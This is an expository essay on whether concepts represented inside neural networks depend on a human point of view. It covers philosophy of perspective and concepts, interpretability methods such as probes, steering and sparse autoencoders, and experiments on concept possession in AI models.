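# Whether the concepts inside AI systems depend on a human point of view

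## What it means for a concept to carry a point of view

Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, convert their input (a sentence, a photograph, a chess position) into long lists of numbers and compute their answers from those lists. Some patterns in the numbers track something, such as the topic of a sentence, and the network uses them in its computation. Researchers call these patterns representations and label them with human words such as "red", "true" or "king safety". Whether the labels fit depends partly on an older philosophical question about which concepts any reasoning creature could grasp and which make sense only to someone who shares a particular point of view.

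The concept "to the left of" seems to carry a point of view, while "mass" does not seem to. Suppose two people sit facing each other across a table, with a cup and a plate between them. One says that the cup is to the left of the plate, and the other says that it is to the right. Both are correct, and they don't disagree about the table, because each is describing it from their own seat. To understand either of them, a listener has to take up that person's seat, at least in thought. If one of them adds that the cup has a mass of 300 grams, the listener can understand this without considering where the speaker sits. The speaker's eyes and hands don't matter either, since a creature with neither could still understand the figure.

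The content of a representation is how it presents the world as being. Content is perspectival when understanding it requires sharing a particular viewpoint, which may be a physical location or, less literally, a set of senses or an upbringing. For example, "to the left of" has perspectival content, while "mass" appears to have little or none.

### Williams, Nagel and Moore

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Bernard Williams (2000) restated an idea from his 1978 book on Descartes. He thought that some of our concepts depend as little as possible on how any particular kind of creature perceives the world. Competent investigators might arrive at these concepts even if their senses and culture were nothing like ours. Williams called the picture of the world built from them the absolute conception. Its opposite is a conception "peculiar" to us, in the old sense of belonging to us in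 particular.

In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, a critical chapter, Hilary Putnam (1992) retells Williams's thought experiment about describing the Earth before it had any observers. Someone might start with green grass and hot days, but would soon notice that they were describing how the grass would have looked to eyes like ours and how the day would have felt to a body like ours. Removing those descriptions leaves what philosophers call the primary qualities, which include size, mass and electric charge. Williams did not think the removed descriptions were false, since we know that grass is green. He also did not think that absolute concepts, the ones that remain, were better, because people need concepts with local roots to understand their own lives.

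Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) considers a point of view that people cannot share. Most bats perceive by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own shrieks. A human scientist faces no special obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works, but would not learn from this what sonar is like for the bat. Imagining yourself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, shows you only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does. A point of view in Nagel's sense is a type that anyone similar enough can take up, rather than something private to one individual, and similarity comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine the bat's sonar roughly.

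A. W. Moore, in *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, defines an absolute representation as one that is not from any point of view, and he links perspective to the way some true representations fail to combine. Suppose someone truly says "It is humid" on 25 June and "It is snowing" on 25 December. Saying "It is humid and it is snowing" cannot convey what made both remarks true. The remarks at the table fail in the same way, since joining them puts the cup both to the left and to the right of the plate. Two statements of mass can be joined without this problem. Moore locates the perspective in the representations and not in the facts. He holds that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view, and a description of where everything on the table is and which way each person faces would seem to convey the facts there.

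These accounts classify some concepts differently. "To the left of" plainly fails Moore's test, yet almost any creature with a front and a top could learn it, so Williams's alien investigators might well have the same concept. What sonar feels like to a bat does not depend on where the bat is perched, but only bats, or creatures much like them, can understand it. So a concept can be perspectival because its correct use depends on the user's position, or because only a certain kind of creature can understand it. A language model, which learns from text, lacks a physical position and, separately, human senses.

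Neither sort of perspective turns a claim into a matter of opinion. In "Cat's Whiskers" (London Review of Books, 1997), a review of a book by Moore, Jerry Fodor objected to calling a sentence like "It's raining" subjective. What the sentence conveys depends on where and when someone says it, but whether it is raining there and then is a matter of fact. Fodor suggested "red is warmer than green" as a better example of a subjective claim.

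### The objection that every conception is somebody's

The main objection to the distinction is that no conception is free of a viewpoint. Even "mass" is a term from human theories, and people chose to describe the world with it. Putnam made this objection when he denied that language divides into a part that describes the world "as it is anyway" and a part that describes our contribution. A more sweeping version starts from a theory of meaning, on which understanding a concept means knowing what follows from it. What follows depends on everything else the thinker accepts, so every concept belongs to an outlook.

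The usual reply is that perspective comes in degrees. Williams granted that all our conceptions are ours but denied that this makes them all equally local. People can notice, from within their own thinking, that political concepts depend on their history in a way that the concepts of physics do not. Nagel likewise described objectivity as a direction in which understanding can move, and left open whether that movement has an end. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes Nagel's stages as stepping back from the viewpoint of the individual, then of the community, the nation and the species. Putnam himself provides a good example of one such step. What counts as "hot" depends partly on human bodies and partly on what the speaker is doing, and giving a temperature in degrees removes that dependence.

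Fodor was blunter. He said that his cat has long whiskers regardless of anyone's perspective, and that he would give up any theory of meaning that cast doubt on this.

Putnam had a further, more damaging argument. Williams wanted the absolute conception to explain how people come to have both it and their local conceptions, much as the laws of optics, given the positions of everything in a scene, explain why Ermintrude looks tiny to Elmer on his hilltop and why he looks tiny to her. Putnam replied that physics can predict which noises and ink marks people will make, but cannot explain how those marks describe anything. His later *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* applies this objection to Williams's definition of "absolute", which relies on investigators coming to agree. Agreement is a notion about meaning, and Williams conceded that such notions do not reduce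 to physics. Williams had already answered that an account of meaning need not belong to the absolute conception at all. This seems right, but it requires him to give up some of his original ambition, because a conception that leaves out meaning cannot by itself explain how anyone conceives of anything. Even so, "mass" depends less on a point of view than "hot" does, whether or not any concept is fully independent of one, and sorting the concepts found in neural networks requires only that comparison.

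### Origin, content and access

Arguments about machine concepts often fail to separate where a representation came from, what it represents, and who could grasp it. For example, someone might argue that a language model's concept of mass must carry a human point of view because the model learned it from human writing. They would be drawing a conclusion about what the concept represents and who could grasp it from a fact about where it came from.

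A concept can have a human origin without carrying a human point of view, as the history of "mass" shows. People lifted stones and pushed carts long before they had a theory of mass. *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) describes how physics leaves such origins behind. We first notice that our perceptions come from things acting on our bodies. We then notice that the same properties act on other objects too, and exist when nobody perceives them. The stone that strains your arm, for example, also tips a balance. The property therefore need not resemble the feeling. Finally, we try to conceive of the property by its structure alone, leaving out how it appears to us or to any other perceiver. Our senses supplied the evidence, but a rational creature with none of them could reach the same understanding if it could follow the mathematics.

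A concept that did not come from humans can still depend on a point of view. Suppose a network learned entirely from its own unusual sensors, with no human data. Some of its concepts might make sense only to a system with those sensors, and Williams's definition excludes dependence on any creature's ways of apprehending the world, not just ours.

A concept can depend on a point of view even when the thing it refers to does not. In Nagel's example, a Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon but could never understand the human concept of lightning, which includes how the flash looks. So a researcher who knows that a pattern in a network responds to lightning does not yet know whether its content matches the Martian's concept or the human one.

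A concept is available to people if they already have it, and attainable if they could learn it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses C_M for the set of concepts a machine understands and C_H for the set its human interpreter understands. People may be able to learn some of the concepts in C_M but not in C_H, with effort or a good explanation. The rest, which nobody can effectively translate into human terms, are "alien concepts". Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) add in *Xeno-Interpretability* that whether humans can understand a distinction is independent of how a network encodes it and whether other networks share it, both of which researchers know better how to measure. An experimenter might locate a pattern, record when it is active and change the network's behaviour by altering it, without being able to state what distinction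 it represents.

### A map of what Alice sees

Representing a viewpoint is different from representing something from that viewpoint. A floor plan could mark Alice with a dot and shade the wedge of the room she can see. The plan would represent her viewpoint, but it would not be drawn from there, and anyone could read it from anywhere. Alice's thought that the door is on her left, however, is from her viewpoint. The optics of Elmer and Ermintrude is like the floor plan, since it describes two views without being from either.

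A language model that follows a story may keep track of what Alice can see or what she wrongly believes. This is evidence that the model represents facts about her viewpoint, as a floor plan could, but not yet that it shares her viewpoint or that its own representation has perspectival content.

A plan seems to leave out very little about positions in space, but experience is harder to describe so fully. Nagel thought that forming even a rough conception of a bat's experience requires roughly taking up the bat's point of view. Still, he hoped for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them, and he thought it would most likely succeed in conveying the structure of perception. Such a description might tell a person blind from birth a good deal about seeing, though he expected it to leave something out.

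### Kinds of viewpoint

Williams pointed out that "we" can mean humans as opposed to other possible beings, or a much smaller group. A network's concepts might depend on viewpoints that vary at least as widely. Some viewpoints involve the senses or feelings, since "red" may require colour vision and "grief" may require the capacity to grieve. Others involve position, which "left", "here" and "now" depend on. A community's beliefs are also a viewpoint, because they can differ from the truth, and a system trained on the community's writing might track either the beliefs or the truth.

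Language and culture supply other points of view. Putnam, drawing on Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, discusses an outsider who studies how people use the word "cruel" without entering imaginatively into their concerns. The outsider correctly predicts that they will call torture cruel, but is baffled when they call some apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty. The narrowest point of view is that of the developer, the company that trains a system and decides, for instance, what counts as "harmful".

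### How researchers look inside a network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for studying a network's internal workings. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. Philosophers usually require more before they say that someone has a concept, but the looser definition suits these methods.

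A network computes in stages called layers. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of activations, but a layer that produced only three might give (1.5, 0.5, 3.0) for "The anvil sank" and (0.2, 1.0, 2.8) for "The feather drifted".

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a labelled property off the activations. To build one for heaviness, they collect many sentences, mark each as describing something heavy or something light, and let the probe find the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Say that training gives the weights (2, −1, 0) and the constant −1:

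anvil: (2 × 1.5) − (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 3.0) − 1 = 1.5

feather: (2 × 0.2) − (1 × 1.0) + (0 × 2.8) − 1 = −1.6

A standard function then turns each score into a probability of "heavy", here about 82% for the anvil and 17% for the feather. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain information about heaviness, though the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether the network uses the information a probe detects. Researchers choose a direction, which may be the probe's own weights or the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs, and add some multiple of it to the activations while the network is running. Adding 0.6 times (2, −1, 0) to the feather's activations gives (1.4, 0.4, 2.8). The probe now gives 80% for "heavy", but this follows from the arithmetic alone. The evidence comes from what the later layers do with the altered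 activations, for example whether the network goes on to write that the feather went through the floor.

Used this way, both methods begin with a property that somebody has chosen, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns called features, usually several times as many as there are activations, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding a few features together. Training penalises rebuilding errors and heavy use of the dictionary, so most features stay at zero for any one input. With a dictionary of twelve features, an SAE might split the anvil's (1.5, 0.5, 3.0) into (1, 0, 2) plus (0.5, 0.5, 1) and leave the other ten unused. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name for it, so the human word is chosen after training instead of before.

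Representational similarity is a way to compare two systems whose activations cannot be matched one to one, perhaps because one has three activations per layer and the other has three thousand. Researchers can measure how alike the activations for "anvil", "brick" and "feather" are within each system. If both systems put the anvil close to the brick and far from the feather, they agree on those items, even if their individual activations differ. Agreement about which things are alike does not settle whether humans can grasp the distinctions involved. As Pierucci and colleagues observe, two networks could converge on the same distinction without any human having a concept for it.

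## What it takes for a machine to have a human concept

Suppose someone asks a language model why their pipes burst in January, and it replies that water expands as it freezes. The reply is correct, and a plumber would use the word "water" in the same way. Whether the model has the plumber's concept of water depends on what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about that.

Many theories of concepts separate a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. A plumber knows how water sounds in a blocked drain, and a chemist knows the angle between the bonds in a water molecule. They can still discuss water with each other because both are thinking about the same substance. A language model has plenty of the chemist's kind of information, but none that came from touching or drinking anything. It might share the plumber's concept and differ only in what it stores, or the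 missing experience might leave it with a different concept.

### Recombining thoughts

In a book published in 1982, Gareth Evans held that a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. For example, someone who can think that water is cold and that iron is heavy must also be able to think that iron is cold and that water is heavy. Philosophers call this requirement the generality constraint.

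A language model can write all four sentences, but this is weak evidence, because the constraint applies to the representations behind the sentences. Elisabeth Camp has pointed out that a thinker can meet the constraint more or less fully. An animal might represent a fruit as blue only while looking at a blue fruit, and be unable to do anything useful with that representation. A thinker that forms new combinations without such a stimulus, and reasons with them, meets the constraint more fully. Language models always start from a prompt, but the prompt need not mention water. If someone describes a cold night and a ruined ceiling, and the model represents water freezing in a pipe while working out its answer, that would be fairly good evidence that it meets the constraint more fully.

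Evans's constraint does not require any senses, so a being without eyes, skin or a tongue could satisfy it. But satisfying it does not determine which concept the being has, because a system could recombine its symbols just as freely if they stood for chess pieces.

### Inferential role

Another family of theories identifies a concept by its role in reasoning. To have the concept "and" is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Someone with the concept "water" might infer from "the glass holds water" that the glass holds a liquid and that its contents would put out a candle. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can learn such roles from the relations among words. This seems plausible for inferences from one sentence to another.

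Whether a being without human senses could have the same concept depends on which steps count. Gilbert Harman included steps from perception to thought and from thought to action. On his version, the concept of water includes seeing a puddle and concluding that it is water, and reaching for a glass when thirsty, which would exclude a model that handles only text. If only the steps between sentences count, the model may qualify. Theorists can't count every step, because a child and a chemist would then have different concepts of water, but there is no agreed way to pick out the essential ones. A human point of view can enter the content of "water" more easily on this account than on the others, because a theorist can build more of human life into the concept's role, and fewer other creatures can then share it.

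### Causes and communities

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that a concept's inferential role does not fully determine what it refers to. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical makeup, which Putnam called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have made the same inferences and had the same sensations. Putnam held that the Earth person's word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O and the double's to XYZ. This is externalism, the view that what a concept refers to depends partly on surroundings that the thinker may know nothing about.

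The same case works for language models. If one model were trained on everything people on Earth had written by 1750, and another on everything people on Twin Earth had written by then, the two could end up with exactly the same numbers inside, because the texts match letter for letter. An externalist can still hold that the first model writes about H2O and the second about XYZ, because those are the liquids that the writers drank and washed in. On this view, a model can write about water only if somebody has dealt with water, though that need not be the model itself.

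Social externalists add that people rely on one another to fix what their words refer to. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots could share our concepts in the same way. Suppose a medical chatbot calls a pen mark on someone's skin a tattoo, the user corrects it, and it changes how it uses the word. It has deferred to the user much as the patient would to the doctor. Butlin also draws on Jerry Fodor's and Ruth Millikan's theories that a concept refers to whatever the thinker uses it to keep track of. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can keep track of curlews through a friend who can, and a chatbot could keep track of headaches through patients who report them.

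Butlin did not extend this to bare language models. In his view, what a system represents depends on the job its makers designed or trained it to do. A chatbot for diagnosing leaks has to represent where the water is to give good advice. GPT-3, the 2020 model Butlin had in mind, was trained to predict the next word, and for that it seemed to need to represent only the word "water" and the words that tend to appear with it. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, which Butlin explained by saying that likely sentences are often true. Using the model to find leaks afterwards would not change what it represents, because it was not designed or trained for that job.

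Chatbots and language models are now hard to distinguish. After training a model to predict words, companies train it further to give accurate answers and complete tasks, so today's assistants mostly count as chatbots by Butlin's criterion. It is also doubtful that we can infer what a model's concepts are about from how it was trained, because a system that tracks what a text is about may predict the next word better than one that tracks only words.

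For "water" or "rash", then, the social externalist's answer is that a being without human senses can have the concept. The disputed cases are concepts like "pain" and "red". Some philosophers believe in phenomenal concepts, which only someone who has had the relevant experience can possess. Derek Ball denies that there are any. In Frank Jackson's story, Mary is a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and Ball argues that she can already think about red, because she shares the word with people who have seen it. Butlin adds that even if Ball is wrong, Mary has some concept of red, and it is enough for her to understand "rashes are typically red". (Whether a model might also learn from text how the colours resemble one another is a further question.)

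However, a thinker can refer to the same things we do without sharing our point of view. Nagel's Martian scientist refers to lightning but lacks part of the human concept. Externalism allows a model to think about the same things we do, but leaves open whether its representations have any of the perspectival content ours have. It also introduces a different dependence on people. A model that refers to water by deferring to English speakers depends on those speakers for its reference, although water would exist without them.

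### Concepts as a link between systems

Nicholas Shea argues that concepts link the mind's special-purpose systems for seeing, moving, feeling and finding one's way with its general ability to think things through. Someone wondering whether to carry a full fish tank downstairs combines the concepts of water, glass and stairs. This sets off a simulation in which the water slops to one side and the tank pulls at the arms, and the person decides to empty it first. They may never have had a belief about fish tanks and stairs before.

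Shea does not think these simulations determine what a concept refers to. A creature with sonar could therefore have a concept of water that refers to the same liquid and plays the same linking role as ours but sets off different simulations. Some evidence from neuropsychology also suggests that the sensory and motor side is not essential. Patients who lack the usual motor abilities, and the brain activity that goes with them, can still name a hammer in a picture and explain what it is for.

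Text-only models are harder to judge. Such a model may well contain specialised machinery, for example for adding numbers. But to have a concept of water in Shea's sense, it would also need a general capacity for thought that uses such machinery when the topic is water. Good answers about pipes do not show that it has this capacity.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

All of these accounts assume that the model's word "water" means something. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that it does not. They claim that a word has meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

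Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for all words, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. It is enough that a thought containing Sita's concept of the animal leads her to speak, even if the intention is not conscious.

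They give several reasons why a language model has nothing like this. Before the model processes a text, a program cuts it into frequent strings of characters, which need not be units of meaning. The program gives "bat" the same code whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors (the lists of numbers it works with) indicates that they encode language. Training teaches the language model only which strings tend to follow which.

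Externalists reply that a word's history of use can determine what it refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who knows nothing about Peano except what she read on an unreliable website, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Lucy says something false when she repeats the claim to her teacher. Her claim is still about Peano, because the name came to her with a history of use. The words in a model's training text have such histories too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

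In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed an account of reference that does not rely on intentions. On their account, a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but the name has only one code. When a bank's model produces a credit score for a customer with that name, its output might therefore refer to the boxer Muhammad Ali instead of the customer.

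The point about codes holds only at the start of the computation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that later layers revise each word's vector based on the words before it, so that "bank" after "mud" and "fish" comes to represent a riverbank. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these states affect what it writes. That is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could still insist that the states distinguish two patterns in how a word is used, rather than an animal from a piece of equipment.

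They imagine a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept everything except the conclusion. For the externalist, identical weights can go with different meanings, as with the two 1750 models, because weights alone don't determine meaning. The two sides disagree about whether a difference in meaning requires a difference inside the system.

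If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply the meaning, much as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. They call it "ersatz meaning" and agree that people can learn a great deal by relying on it. The word "water" in the reply about the pipes would then express only the reader's concept, and any point of view that came with it would be the reader's too.

### Theories made to fit human beings

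Cappelen and Dever think the problem lies in existing theories of metasemantics, which explain what makes a word or internal state mean what it does. These theories have drawn nearly all their examples from people. Paul Grice explained meaning by what speakers intend to communicate. Donald Davidson explained it by what makes the best rational sense of a person's actions, given what they perceive. An AI system might have no intentions, perception or actions, in which case neither theory would apply to it without changes.

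In their 2021 book, they repaired the theories by removing the details that fit only humans. For example, data input might replace perception, and data output might replace action. A theory that depends on what the speaker knows might instead depend on what the people who use the output can come to know.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider a more drastic response: something quite different might give an AI system's words their meaning. What GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend, for example, on how the web archive behind its training data extracted and stored text. They do not think that just anything could give words their meaning. If a man claims that his pet rock is saying it's snowing because of the quartz crystals inside it, he must explain how crystals could do that. One way to do so is to show that the supposed contents do what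 contents normally do, such as making sense of a system's behaviour or letting others assess it.

A system's contents might also be alien, whatever determines them. Suppose people in some town are dying younger, and a data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data for the reason. It singles out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. These may share a feature that people have no word for, and that isn't a disease, a kind of violence or anything else they would think to look for. Or suppose a map-making system is free to improve its own methods, and gradually adopts strange projections and symbols that cannot be read one at a time. Its maps might still represent the terrain even if we could no longer understand them. Cappelen and Dever add that even GPT-3's fluent English could, in principle, express something other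 than what English sentences express.

People could easily introduce a word, say "gloobish", for whatever the data-mining system picks out when its red light flashes. But this would give them no better grasp of the content than a person gets from quoting a line of Greek they cannot read. To acquire the concept, they would have to stand in the right relation to the system's way of using it, and they might not know what that relation is.

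### Eklund's criticism and his grades of alienness

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Matti Eklund accepts that there could be alien languages but doubts parts of this argument. One of his examples is a community that would call XYZ "water" because they apply the word to anything that fits a certain description. Cappelen and Dever conclude from such possibilities that externalism is true only of languages that happen to work like ours. Eklund replies that this community might still need some contact with their surroundings for any of their words to mean anything. Once they had that contact, facts internal to them could settle which words meant the same. If that is right, no pattern of inferences could by itself give a language model's "water" a meaning, though human writing might provide the necessary contact.

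Eklund also objects to a regress. If a name's causal history determines what it refers to, one can ask why causal history determines this, and then ask the same about the answer. Cappelen and Dever welcome the regress. Eklund thinks it would make each fact about meaning depend on another without end, which many philosophers consider impossible. He prefers a single general theory that covers every possible language, with narrower theories for particular ones. He also doubts that AI is needed to show that existing theories are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a human who comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so any theory on which thought requires one implies that he doesn't think. He is a more convincing example of a thinker than a language model because he is so much like us.

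When it comes to alien content, Eklund grades the cases by how far they depart from human language:

- The mildest involve odd predicates. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not so observed. People might struggle to learn a language full of such words, but they are still predicates, and Eklund does not count the language as alien in his sense.
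- A language might instead have sentences made of parts that are neither names nor predicates. Agustín Rayo has described one in which strings of symbols, all of a single type, pick out sets of possible situations somewhat as coordinates pick out points.
- Most alien of all would be a language that describes the world without sentences that are true or false. "Ouch" has no truth conditions either, but it does not describe anything.

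How a language looks is a poor guide to its grade. "Socrates Plato" looks like nonsense, but people could easily adopt a convention on which it meant that Socrates is Plato, and only the notation would be unusual. Conversely, if language models process sentences very differently from us, their English might look ordinary but have an alien underlying structure. Eklund only speculates about this, and grants that it may be more reasonable to think their sentences mean what ours do. He takes the possibility more seriously for a language that such systems develop by themselves. It seems that people could learn grue-like concepts with effort, but it is much less clear that anyone could learn to think in sentences without truth conditions.

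### Putting concept possession to the test

Researchers have tried to test some of these requirements experimentally. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick used requirements from Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and act as causes in the mind. They tested five image networks on drawings of simple shapes. The drawings fell into 18 classes with made-up names, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

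The networks passed three of the four tests, with some reservations:

- *Grounding.* The networks had to change their labels when the relevant feature of a drawing changed, and they were right about 98% of the time. When the training drawings had a misleading link between class and colour that held in 99% of cases, the networks with earlier training on other images still scored about 75%, where guessing would give under 6%.
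- *Reusable types.* A probe that had learned to detect "vertical" in some classes had to detect it in others. It managed this about 75% of the time after training on very few classes, and did better with more.
- *Modularity.* Removing one feature from the activations, such as layout, had to leave the others intact, and it largely did.
- *Causation.* Once layout was gone, a network should no longer have been able to tell apart two classes that differed only in layout. Every network still could.

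Lovering and Pavlick did not conclude that the networks lacked concepts. Their removal method erased only information that a linear probe could find, and they reported results after a single round, which removes the most prominent trace of a feature. The limits of the tools available in 2022 may therefore explain the failure. More rounds of the same method made the networks worse at every feature, including those that should have stayed intact. Their grounding test used human labels as the correct answers, so it tested specifically for human concepts. A network that sorted the drawings by some distinction of its own would have failed, however well it reasoned with that distinction. The test also used images, so it could not have been given to a text-only model.

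Beckmann and Queloz sort newer evidence from language models into levels of understanding. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model links many descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected behaviour, which Lovering and Pavlick had been unable to show. Beckmann and Queloz also want a feature to be capable of error, and they think training can make this possible by giving the feature a function that it may fail to perform.

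At the next level, a model connects its features into a representation of how things are. Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only by predicting the next move in lists of moves. Researchers found that its activations encoded the state of the whole board, and when they altered this encoded state, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This counts against Butlin's assumption that a system trained to predict symbols will represent only symbols. The researchers could also decode the discs more easily as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white, so the model represented each disc relative to the player whose turn it was.

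The highest level is principled understanding, where a model replaces memorised cases with a rule. A small network learned addition that wraps round at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the training examples, and later developed a method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle and also works on sums outside those examples.

None of these levels requires human senses. A model could have a feature that responded to "water", "agua" and "what comes out of the tap", and connect it to freezing and burst pipes, without ever having felt anything wet. But Beckmann and Queloz also describe such a model as organised differently from a human mind. Language models run many mechanisms side by side, some principled and some little more than word association, and the principled ones do not always determine the output. One model contained a circuit that handled syllogisms correctly,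 but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, such as that all apples are vegetations. A model might therefore use something close to the plumber's concept of water in one answer and rely on familiar phrases about water in the next, and a reader could not tell which from the answers alone.

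## How interpretability finds a concept, and where the researcher's categories enter

People and AI models can give the same correct answer to a puzzle while using different concepts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from that year on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle illustrates a simple idea, such as "inside" or "above", with a few pairs of grids that show before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and compared the results with data from an earlier study of people.

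OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for about 76% of the puzzles, and people for 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by the digits that stood for them, and took the second. This gave the right answer without using the colours' positions in the row. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and numbers less often.

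The models received each grid as a table of digits, while people saw a picture. Nobody tested whether people given only the digits would also reason about cells and numbers, so the format may explain part of the difference. When the models received pictures instead, o3's score fell to 29%, although it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. One reason was that the models often misjudged the size of the grid and so failed to apply a rule they had found.

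Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two human-centred biases that bear on results like these. One is concluding that a model lacks an ability when its failure had another cause, such as a misread picture. The other is dismissing a model's strategy as not genuine because people would do it differently. Beger and colleagues avoid calling the unintended rules incorrect, but they group together rules of very different quality. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which would fail on a slightly different puzzle. To decide what was inside a shape, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether neighbouring empty cells connected to the edge of the grid, which is much like how a mathematician might define "outside".

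A new puzzle could expose Claude's shortcut. But if two rules, such as one about objects and one about cells, give the same answer for every possible grid, no puzzle can show which one a model uses. Researchers then have to look at how the model computes the answer.

### From a human word to a direction in a network

Researchers who look inside a network usually start from a human concept too. Pierucci and colleagues list sentiment, truth, refusal and personality among the concepts researchers have searched for. Researchers will not search for a distinction they have never thought of. One older method, Network Dissection, compares the units of an image network with a fixed list of objects, parts, materials and colours, so a unit that responds to something else has no good match on the list.

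Labelling the examples brings in more of the researcher's judgement. To build a probe for heaviness, somebody has to decide whether a suitcase is heavy, and whether a heavy silence counts. The choice of contrasting examples matters as much. If most of the heavy things in the sentences are made of metal and most of the light things are not, the probe may learn to detect metal. (Probes for truth face the same difficulty, because most of what people believe is true.)

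The researcher then has to choose what kind of pattern to fit. A common choice is a concept vector, a direction in the activations that separates examples of the concept from other examples. In an image network, it might separate striped pictures from random ones. The researcher can then measure how much a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". But a concept need not be a direction. Some language models store the days of the week around a circle, which suits a sequence that starts again after Sunday. A probe fitted to a straight line from early to late in the week would miss the circle.

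Interventions can show that the network uses the pattern, but they don't show what to call it. Suppose steering along the "heavy" direction makes a model write that a feather went through the floor. A direction for "made of metal" might have the same effect. To tell the two apart, a researcher could test the direction on sentences about a sack of wet sand, which is heavy but not metal, and a scrap of tin foil, which is metal but light. This works only if the researcher has already thought of metal as an alternative.

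Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features only after training it, but their categories still affect the result. They decide how many features the dictionary should have, and therefore whether "dog" is one feature or fifty. They then name the features using concepts they already have. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers tend to judge these tools by whether the features have coherent, readable labels. A feature that nobody can name therefore looks like a fault in the tool, though it might reflect something interesting about the network.

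### Checks against false discoveries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

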